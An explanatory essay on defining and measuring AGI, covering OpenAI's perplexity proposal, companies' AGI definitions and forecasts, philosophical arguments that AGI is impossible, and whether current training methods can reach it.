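Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like", looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and does the same for every other token. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

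log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gave "really" a probability of 10%, "like" 50% and "chocolate" 20%. The negative natural logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61. Their average, the log-perplexity, is about 1.54, which gives a perplexity of about 4.6. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0.

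OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed the measure on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most other techniques use intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. If he is right, better prediction is the main source of new abilities. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that OpenAI saw as the score fell. The third column below gives each score as the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct token.

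| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| An unnamed later model | 0.76 | 47% | New results on open mathematical problems |
| Expected next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

A chatbot and a machine that does original mathematics thus differ by ten percentage points in guessing accuracy. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which score. A company can therefore treat a falling score as a sign that a new ability may be near, but it can't tell from the score which ability to test for.

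### What perplexity leaves out

Mint's *Explained* quotes four weaknesses that Pachocki himself listed: companies use different test data, the score does not correspond to any task people care about, it does not reflect gains made after the first stage of training, and nobody knows the lowest possible score.

Comparing companies is partly a technical problem because their models split text into tokens differently. If one model splits a file into 1,000 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.8, while another splits it into 800 and has a log-perplexity of 1.0, the first has the better (lower) score, even though both predicted the whole file equally well (1,000 × 0.8 = 800 × 1.0). Dividing each model's total by the file's length in bytes removes this difference. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggested this for future comparisons. He could already report a log-perplexity of 0.819 for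 his company's MAI-2 base model because it uses OpenAI's tokens and OpenAI gave him access to its test data.

Perplexity does not measure some large gains in ability. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Yet GPT-5, released between them, scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on the ten-domain test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after the base model stage, especially in step-by-step reasoning, which does not lower perplexity.

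Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured this effect in 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. He used perplexity and release date to predict their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% as fast as the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. The margin of error on that percentage runs from 35% to 75%. If the same holds for companies' private models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

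OpenAI's figures come from parts of its own codebase that it kept out of training, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train on more code, so a test on code may exaggerate their progress. Ivanov got much the same result with code, web pages and other text, which weakens the objection for the models he tested. He also pointed out that a developer could cheat by building a model that never produces the letter Z. However capable the model was, its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it would give that text a probability of zero.

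The comparison with people is harder to fix. OpenAI wants to limit superintelligence relative to humans, but its table of scores includes none for humans. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested people in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) and found them worse at the task than even small models of the time. By this measure, machines overtook people years ago, when they still failed at much ordinary work. Perplexity can rank similar base models, but it cannot place them on a human scale, although the term "model IQ" suggests that it does.

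### Google DeepMind's three criteria

Google DeepMind has no single definition either. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) quotes the company's 2025 wording, "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Shane Legg, its chief AGI scientist, used a different threshold on the company's podcast in December 2025. He defined "minimal AGI" as AI that can do the cognitive things people can typically do, and gave it an even chance of existing by 2028. He said "full AGI", which covers everything human minds can do, would follow some years later.

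Demis Hassabis uses the term only for something like Legg's full version. Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal profile from October 2026, reports that he means the full cognitive range of the human brain. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, paraphrases this as "a broad range of abilities", a much easier standard to meet.

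Hassabis also proposes testing whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1901 could reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). Almost none of the physicists alive in 1901 made those discoveries, so the test would show whether a machine can do what the best human minds have done. A machine that failed it could still be able to do what most people do.

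His dates have moved quickly:

| When he spoke | Estimate | Dates this implies |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | End of 2030 to end of 2035 |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By spring 2031 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly sooner | About 2030 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | Mid-2029 to mid-2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

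The December, May and October figures are in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, and those for April and June are in a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In ten months, the middle of Hassabis's range moved about four years earlier, from mid-2033 to spring 2029. He now expects the demanding kind of AGI around the date by which Legg gave the easier kind an even chance.

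### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dislikes the term AGI. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) he called it imprecise and burdened with science fiction and hype, and wrote of "powerful AI" instead. He listed its properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing.
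- It can use everything a person working remotely can use, such as video, a keyboard and the internet.
- It can work alone for hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its developers can run millions of copies, each working some 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.
- The copies can work separately or together.

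He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The list combines the intelligence of a single copy with the number of copies, which depends on how many chips the company owns. One copy running slowly on one machine could meet every condition about ability and still not fit the definition.

Amodei thought in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or take much longer. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government to expect it in late 2026 or early 2027. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it could be as little as one to two years away (2027 or 2028). His dates slipped a little, while Hassabis's moved earlier. The two men now give nearly the same years, but they are predicting different things, so neither forecast is evidence for the other.

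### Superintelligence at Meta and Microsoft, AGI at DeepSeek

Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2024 that Meta would build general intelligence, but told The Verge that he had no short definition of it. By July 2025 the goal was "personal superintelligence". In a public letter, he described an assistant that knows its users deeply and helps them pursue their own aims, and he contrasted this with the approach of companies that want to automate all valuable work. He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and called the rest of the decade decisive. He specified who should benefit from superintelligence but did not define it by a level of ability that could be tested.

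Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, introduced Microsoft's goal of "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. He used the term for very advanced AI that always serves people, has limited autonomy, and mostly works on particular problems such as medical diagnosis or clean energy. Microsoft's goal is therefore closer to Drexler's collection of services than to most definitions of AGI. A year later, however, Suleyman still wrote of delivering "safe, contained, and aligned AGI in the next few years".

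The Chinese company DeepSeek aims to create the first true AGI, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that AGI might take two, five or ten years but would come within his lifetime. He said his staff did not agree on how to get there, and he gave no criterion for what would count as AGI.

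### The statements on the five choices

| Statement | Tasks | Reference standard | Threshold | Performance or learning | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's level 2 | Basic problem solving | Person with a doctorate | Equal | Performance | No tools for the person |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Cognitive | "Humans" | Most tasks | Performance | Not stated |
| Legg, minimal AGI | Cognitive | Typical person | Everything such a person can usually do | Mainly performance | Not stated |
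| Hassabis | Cognitive, including discovery | The human brain at its best | Full range | Both | Only knowledge up to 1901, in the Einstein test |
| Amodei, powerful AI | Anything done through a computer | Nobel Prize winner | Most relevant fields | Performance | Internet, tools, millions of copies |
| Zuckerberg | Whatever each user wants | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Knowledge of the user's life |
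| Suleyman | Chosen problems, such as diagnosis | Experts in the field | Not stated | Performance | Limited autonomy |
| DeepSeek | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Clerk, the hypothetical office system, trailed the median worker in two of ten groups of tasks. If desk tasks represent cognitive tasks, Clerk meets Google DeepMind's published definition but not Legg's or Hassabis's. None of the definitions in the table limits running costs, so a system could qualify under any of them however expensive it was to run.

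### Evidence, interest or both

Tom's Guide attributes part of Hassabis's confidence in his shorter dates to progress in agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and use tools. He called today's agents a practice run for AGI. In April he had named lasting learning from experience, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems. Tom's Guide still listed all three as missing when it reported his October forecast, so the new date reflects how fast the field is moving more than a solution to any of these problems.

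Hassabis also had other motives. He acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI seriously. He leads Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and would benefit from faith in AI science. In August he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, during what Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, describes as a restructuring after model delays and prominent departures. He was already shortening his AGI forecast in the spring, so a wish to draw attention away from the August upheaval poorly explains the trend.

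Fletcher and Khan call company definitions "political instruments" that direct attention to certain abilities and justify existing business models. Meta fits this description best. It sells smart glasses, and Zuckerberg expected such glasses to become people's main computers because they can see and hear what the wearer does. His own explanation was that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably. That might be a reason to expect superintelligence, but it isn't a reason to expect that superintelligence to be personal.

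Microsoft's contract with OpenAI explains the timing of its announcement. The contract restricted Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own until 28 October 2025, and Suleyman presented his superintelligence team nine days later. The emphasis on control and human benefit may well be sincere, since Suleyman had written about containing AI before he joined Microsoft.

Commercial interest does not predict every change in what companies say about AGI. When Altman called AGI an unhelpful term in August 2025, OpenAI's board could reportedly still cut off some of Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI, so OpenAI had reason to keep the term important. He may have wanted to reassure Microsoft while the two companies renegotiated, but he had already said much the same in 2024. Anthropic was also raising money while its predicted dates moved later, and a company that cared only about creating excitement would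 have moved them earlier. However, Anthropic could delay its dates without admitting a mistake, because Amodei had given the earliest possible year rather than the most likely one.

OpenAI is open about having both motives for its perplexity proposal. Publishing the scores helps competitors judge where OpenAI stands, and OpenAI says that its pause in training and evaluation in September came "at a real competitive cost". Common limits would also bind those competitors, and OpenAI argues that without such limits the more cautious developer loses ground. This argument for shared rules is sound, and a company in the lead has a particular reason to make it.

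Anthropic has not published comparable scores and prefers tests of what models can do. Mowshowitz notes that after its stock-market listing, the company was in a legally restricted "quiet period" until 14 December 2026. Securities law can affect what a company says about its progress, so silence during such a period is weak evidence of what its leaders think.

### Disagreement among the people who build the systems

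Colleagues of these executives often use other criteria. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI". An AI agent passes what he calls the Economic Turing Test if an employer hires it for a job without knowing it is a machine. He would call AI transformative once it can pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. This criterion is much closer to OpenAI's Charter than to Amodei's country of geniuses, and it shares the Charter's problem that automation changes the price of the work being measured.

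Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2025 that a company announcing its own AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He said he would look instead for economic growth of 10% a year. That standard depends on how fast firms and governments adopt a technology, so a very capable system could fail to meet it for decades.

Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist while Zuckerberg was promising superintelligence. He rejected the term AGI, spoke instead of "advanced machine intelligence", and doubted that language models could reach it. He left in late 2025 to start a company pursuing a different AI design. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, told The New York Times in 2024 that talk of AGI was "about creating God", and that as an atheist he did not believe in it. Mistral still builds language models, so a company can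 do this work without AGI as its goal.

Others accept the goal but doubt their employers. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, wrote when he left in October 2024 that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for it. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, warned at a conference in November 2025 that AI could take over most human work within twenty years, and said technology companies should tell the public about the danger. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind have reservations about perplexity because a low score does not prove that a model is accurate.

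These people are prominent enough for reporters to quote, and they may be no more typical of their colleagues than the executives are. Ordinary employees have had reasons to keep quiet. In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism. Six of them signed anonymously.

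## Arguments that AGI is impossible in principle

The usual case for thinking that AGI is possible resembles Chalmers's argument from brain emulation, but claims less:

1. A brain is a physical system, and its workings account for what a person can do.
2. A computer can simulate any physical process as accurately as the purpose requires.
3. An accurate enough simulation of a brain, with suitable inputs and outputs, would do whatever the brain does.
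4. A machine could therefore do everything a person can do.

"Could" means only that no law of nature or mathematics rules out the simulation. The argument doesn't require anyone to know how to build it or be able to pay for it. The simulation also only has to behave as a healthy brain might, without predicting every signal in a particular brain, because nerve cells are noisy and people keep their skills when something like caffeine slightly alters their brain activity.

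Opponents reject different parts of the argument that a computer could achieve general intelligence by simulating the brain. Roger Penrose accepts that the brain is physical but denies that a computer can simulate all of its physics. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith also deny that a computer can simulate the brain, because they think no mathematics can adequately describe such a complex system. Hubert Dreyfus and Ragnar Fjelland doubt that a brain is enough without a body and a life among other people. John Searle accepts that the simulation might behave like a person but denies that it would understand anything. Iris van Rooij and colleagues accept that a suitable program may exist but deny that anyone could find it in a realistic amount of time.

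### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. For any system F that is strong enough for arithmetic and consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, he showed how to construct a statement about whole numbers, G, that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. A proof of G in F would make F inconsistent, so F cannot prove G, and G is true.

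The philosopher John Lucas, in a 1961 paper, and Penrose, a mathematical physicist, in books of 1989 and 1994, used this result to argue that the mind is not a computer:

1. If a mathematician's mind works like a computer program, then some formal system F yields exactly the statements that the mathematician can establish.
2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its own statement G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
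4. F therefore does not yield everything the mathematician can establish. The same goes for any other formal system, so the mind does not work like a program.

The argument still has supporters. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), from Against Professional Philosophy, lists it among the serious challenges to the computational theory of mind.

The argument's weak point is the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. As the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960, a person can prove only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that as well. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent. But a system that captured everything a human mathematician can establish would be too complicated for anyone to check its consistency. People are also poor judges of consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from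 axioms that seemed obvious to him, until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

Lucas replied that people who discover a contradiction correct it, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything. But a programmer can write a program that revises its assumptions when they conflict. Penrose responded in 1994 with a new version of the argument, in which the mathematician supposes "I am F" and derives a contradiction. David Chalmers objected that the contradiction comes from the assumption that the mathematician knows their own reasoning is sound. This assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not the mind is a machine.

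It is also unclear why failing to prove G should count as a lack of intelligence. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made this point in 1962 with a sentence like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true, and everyone else can consistently assert it, but nobody would conclude that Lucas is less intelligent than they are.

Penrose thinks the brain relies on physics that no computer can simulate, probably an effect of gravity on quantum states. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that on this view human thought might still be a kind of computation, but one that no ordinary computer could carry out. An engineer who understood the physics might then build a machine that used it. So even if Penrose is right, his argument rules out AGI only on ordinary computers.

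### Tacit knowledge and the need for a body

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers would never have everyday intelligence because it rests on tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words. A cyclist can't explain how she keeps her balance, and an experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can name a symptom. He held that a computer can use only facts and rules that someone has stated explicitly. In his view, people notice what matters in a situation because they have bodies, needs and an upbringing, and no list of facts could replace these.

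He was largely right about the AI of his time, when programmers wrote the rules by hand. The book also classified activities by how far programmers could automate them, and later systems proved parts of that classification wrong.

| Activity | Dreyfus's view in 1972 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Only partly programmable | Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 |
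| Recognising varied and distorted patterns | Beyond any program | Neural networks became good at naming the objects in photographs after 2012 |
| Translating language according to its context | Beyond any program | Language models routinely use the surrounding text to choose between meanings |

In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, Hubert Dreyfus wrote that no program could play even amateur chess. Two years later he lost to MacHack, a chess program from MIT. He said afterwards that he had been describing the programs of 1965 and had not made a prediction.

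The systems in the table succeeded because a computer does not have to work from stated facts and rules. A neural network follows explicit rules of arithmetic, but nobody writes down rules for recognising a cat. The network learns the skill from examples, and its engineers cannot fully put that skill into words. Dreyfus took neural networks more seriously in the 1992 edition of his book, but he still doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had human needs and something like a human body.

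Fjelland, a philosopher of science at the University of Bergen, revived this part of the argument in *Why General Artificial Intelligence Will Not Be Realized* (2020). He granted that narrow AI had made impressive progress, but held that AGI is impossible in principle because computers are not "in the world", meaning that they don't grow up, belong to a culture or act among other people. He also drew on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who argues that people learn about causes by intervening and seeing what changes, and that nobody can learn about causes from data alone.

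But nothing in principle prevents a machine from acting in the world. Engineers could build a robot and let it spend twenty years among people. Even a program without a body can intervene and observe the effect by changing a line of code and running the result. Guerzhoy reads Pearl's point as a doubt about what language models can learn from text, which is a much weaker claim than that no machine could reason about causes.

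Fjelland could reply that a robot would still have nothing at stake, since it is never hungry or ashamed. That reply works if competence depends on caring about the outcome. Chess and translation evidently don't require caring, but comforting a bereaved client might. Voss and Jovanović cite Helen Keller to show that intelligence needs few senses, but her case doesn't settle the matter, because she had touch, a body and a devoted teacher. The argument is therefore most plausible against definitions of AGI that include physical and social skills. Its prediction about desk work can be tested.

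### Minds as complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Smith, a philosopher, argue that AGI is impossible. They say engineers cannot build it without a mathematical model of human intelligence that a computer can run. Human intelligence belongs to a complex system made up of the brain, the body and their surroundings, and they hold that no adequate model of such a system is possible.

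Landgrebe and Smith argue that conversation is complex in a way that equations cannot capture, because it has no fixed list of variables. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the same few bodies keep obeying the same laws. In a conversation, the speakers' aims change as they talk, a word can acquire a new meaning halfway through, and a third person may join in. Landgrebe and Smith say machine learning does not solve the problem because it works only if future cases resemble the training data.

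In a 2019 paper they applied this to dialogue, arguing that learned models, though successful at translation, could not be extended to human dialogue in its full generality. Six years later, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which they had instructed to play a human character. The judges took the model for the human 73% of the time. This doesn't refute the paper's claim, read strictly, because five minutes of small talk is not dialogue in its full generality. But learned models got much further with conversation than the paper's argument suggested they would.

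The argument assumes that a machine must model a system to match what the system can do, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov without any model of his brain. Predicting a complex system is also different from producing behaviour of the same kind. Meteorologists can't say whether it will rain in Geneva on a given day next spring, but their simulations can generate a realistic spring day. Likewise, an AI system that answers a customer's complaint has to give one of many acceptable answers and doesn't have to predict what a particular clerk would have written.

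Landgrebe and Smith can reply that chess has fixed rules, while life keeps changing, and so does what counts as an acceptable answer. This is a difficulty for any system that stops learning after training. People face it too, because they meet each new situation with only what they have learned and inherited. They cope fairly well, which shows that a changing world still has enough regularity for a learner to use.

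### The Chinese room

Searle's argument, from his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, concerns understanding. He imagined himself, a man who knows no Chinese, in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out the shapes that the rules prescribe and passes them back. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. In later work he put the reasoning into steps:

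1. A program manipulates symbols according to their form alone.
2. A mind understands what its symbols mean.
3. Manipulating symbols by their form is not enough for understanding what they mean.
4. Running a program is therefore not enough for having a mind.

Critics mostly reply that the man is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that he would be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the system reply that a second mind, which understands Chinese, might then exist in the same head without his knowledge. Each side relies on an intuition that the other does not share. The intuition that the room understands nothing may also be unreliable, because a rulebook good enough to pass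 would be far larger than any library, and a man using it might need centuries to answer one question.

Searle held that "only a machine could think", and that brains are machines of the right kind. He accepted that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. He denied only that a machine could think merely by running a program.

Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't affect most definitions of AGI, because he stipulates that the room answers as well as a native speaker. The definitions from OpenAI's Charter, Morris and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues, and Legg and Hutter all concern what a system does, so Clerk, the invented office system, would get the same score whether or not it understood its tasks. The argument matters if general intelligence requires consciousness, as Chella and Manzotti think. It also matters to someone who wants to know whether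 a chatbot means what it writes.

People sometimes use Searle's Chinese room thought experiment to argue that AI's capabilities are limited. In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) draws partly on it to argue that neural networks lack the structure for "genuine understanding" and so cannot become AGI at any scale. The argument also has to assume that a system without genuine understanding will eventually fail at some task. The thought experiment cannot support that assumption, because the man in the room never fails, even though he doesn't understand Chinese.

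### Learning to behave like a person

Guerzhoy finds that many sceptics accept that a computer could do the task and that a neural network could represent the method, but doubt that training could find the method from a feasible amount of data. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) tried to prove a claim of this kind. They grant that cognition is a form of computation and that AGI is possible in principle, but they reject the belief that it is inevitable or close. They argue that AGI is unachievable in practice for a mathematical reason that faster chips or larger data sets would not remove.

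The reason is intractability. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n, such as n² or n³. A method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps for a problem of size 100. If the number of steps instead doubles each time n grows by one, the same problem takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which would take about 40,000 years on a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second.

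Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, at no cost. Her task is a problem they call AI-by-Learning.

| | AI-by-Learning |
|---|---|
| What she has | A way to draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it |
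| | A maximum program length, K, which represents her computer's memory |
| What she must find | A program no longer than K whose behaviour is human-like slightly more often than chance would make it |

The program, A, has to satisfy this condition:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation drawn from D and encoded in n bits, and A(s) is the program's behaviour in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the subset a person might show in situation s. The fraction |B_s| ÷ |B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) can be very small, as long as it does not shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/n.

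This is an extremely low standard. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten are human-like in each situation, so that a random choice is right 1% of the time. With situations of 100 bits and a margin of 1/n², the program has to be right 1.01% of the time. Dr Ingenia's method may also fail on most attempts, provided its chance of success is not negligible. Van Rooij and colleagues made the problem this easy so that a proof of its difficulty would apply all the more to real engineers, who have worse data and want far better results.

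### How the proof works

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. Given examples that each pair a string of n bits with a single bit, and a promise that one of two cases holds, the task is to tell which. Either a short, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no short program, however slow, predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. These cases are very different, but they can be hard to tell apart because a simple hidden rule can produce bits that look random to anyone who doesn't know it, as a good cipher does.

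Van Rooij and colleagues show that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning quickly could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly:

1. Suppose that a fast method, M, solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat the strings as situations and the single bits as behaviours, so that there are only two possible behaviours.
3. Run M on these examples many times. Each run produces a program.
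4. Test every program on fresh examples and keep the most accurate.
5. If it does clearly better than a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that none does.

The answer will be right with high probability. If a perfect program exists, M will almost certainly find a program that beats chance in one of its runs. If no short program beats chance, M cannot produce one. Every step is fast, so the procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. This contradicts Hirahara's result, so M cannot exist.

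The theorem is that no fast method can solve AI-by-Learning for *every* possible distribution of examples. It depends on an unproved conjecture, which nearly all computer scientists believe, that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve, even with the help of random choices.

Van Rooij and colleagues go much further, arguing that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. They extend this claim to single abilities such as language and perception. They also argue that engineers cannot avoid the theorem by building a mind piece by piece, because a fast method of combining the pieces would again solve the whole problem. The Dutch trade publication Computable reports van Rooij as calling AGI with human-level cognition "impossible". The paper makes the weaker claim that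 such a system is astronomically unlikely in the short run.

### Any distribution, or the human one

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the meaning of D changes during the argument. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof lets D be any distribution from which a computer can quickly draw examples. The proof has to allow this because, as they say, the cases of Perfect-vs-Chance have nothing to do with people. A method that learned human behaviour perfectly might be useless on those cases, and then it would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction.

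To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in it with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no machine can learn to label the photographs, but neural networks have done this well since 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones, a task a beginner could program in a few minutes.

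A class of problems can be intractable even though many of its members are easy. Guerzhoy's example is satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each of a set of variables to meet a list of conditions. No known method solves every such problem quickly, but the problem is easy if each condition involves only two variables. Similarly, the theorem shows that some distributions are too hard to learn, but not that human behaviour is one of them.

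There is good reason to think that the learning problem AGI poses is not typical of all possible problems. Chess players make legal moves, speakers mostly follow the grammar of their language, and natural images have edges and repeated textures. A learning method can exploit this structure if its design already favours the right kind of pattern, which researchers call an inductive bias. The networks that first did well on ImageNet were built to detect the same small features everywhere in a picture. The No Free Lunch theorem is no obstacle here, because an engineer needs a bias that helps on this problem, not on every possible one.

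Van Rooij answered on social media that the proof does not treat the distribution D as completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to sample from it quickly. Guerzhoy replies that this condition excludes far too little, because it still allows strings that no speaker would utter and behaviour generated by a cryptographic function designed to be unpredictable.

A defender of the theorem could also argue that, because people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, some human behaviour might consist of the results of algorithms that nobody can learn from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that this argument works. If the data include the intermediate steps on the paper, learning may become much easier. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key that a person used to encrypt a message, no learner could predict the result, but neither could another human, so the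 failure would hardly count against a machine's intelligence.

Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. In a later paper on the pitfalls of using AI in psychology, van Rooij and Guest still describe AI systems as decoys that cannot scale. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AGI is feasible, and human behaviour may still be intractable to learn. Proving that it is would require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. His objection to the existing proof seems decisive, because the theorem is not about human behaviour, as it would need to be to support the conclusion.

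### What each argument would exclude

| Argument | What it bears on | Which machines it excludes, if sound | Whether it would also exclude human intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Penrose | Capability in mathematics | Ordinary computers | No, since it credits people with an ability that no program has |
| Dreyfus and Fjelland | Capability | Machines without a body and an upbringing | No |
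| Landgrebe and Smith | Capability | All computers | In part: people also learn from a past that differs from the future |
| Searle | Understanding | None, if AGI means ability | Only if it also applied to nerve cells, which Searle denies |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | Capability | Systems that learn from examples of human behaviour | The theorem would not, but the wider conclusion might |

Like the man in Searle's Chinese room, a single nerve cell does not understand Chinese, yet billions of them together make up a person who does. Searle attributed this understanding to the causal powers of brains, but he could not say which powers those are, so engineers cannot use his argument to tell whether a new machine has them.

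Children's ability to learn language is a problem for van Rooij and colleagues' argument. A child learns a language within a few years from examples of what other people say and do, which would be impossible if learning language from examples were intractable for every learner. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that a child starts with a human brain, which is already suited to human languages. That is surely true, but it means the right starting structure makes the problem tractable, and the theorem does not show that engineers can't find one.

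Guerzhoy's 2026 paper makes a similar point about evolution. If physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language, and producing such creatures is intractable, then either the conjecture behind the theorem is false or something exponentially unlikely happened. He finds it easier to doubt the conjecture. But evolution can be explained without rejecting the conjecture, because it didn't have to solve AI-by-Learning. It worked by keeping whatever survived, with no examples of human behaviour to copy. Engineers are not confined to AI-by-Learning either. Someone who scanned a brain to simulate it would have information about how the behaviour arises, which Dr Ingenia's perfect data does not include.

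## Whether present methods can reach AGI

No known proof rules out a machine with general intelligence, so the practical dispute is about methods. Critics name abilities that they think large neural networks cannot acquire through current training methods, even with a good harness. The question for each ability is whether more of the same training is closing the gap or the design would have to change.

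### Learning after training

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after a system is deployed. Language models lack it because their parameters stay fixed between rounds of training. Those rounds come only every few months, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*.

Developers could keep adjusting the parameters as new conversations come in, but this tends to damage what the model has already learned, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a toy model with two parameters, a and b, might turn a pair of inputs (x, y) into the output a × x + b × y. It has learned that (1, 1) should give 4, with both parameters at 2. If it is then trained only on a new example, in which (1, 0) should give 5, a rises to 5 but b stays the same because y is zero. The model now gives 7 for the old example, even though it could have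 fit both examples with a = 5 and b = −1.

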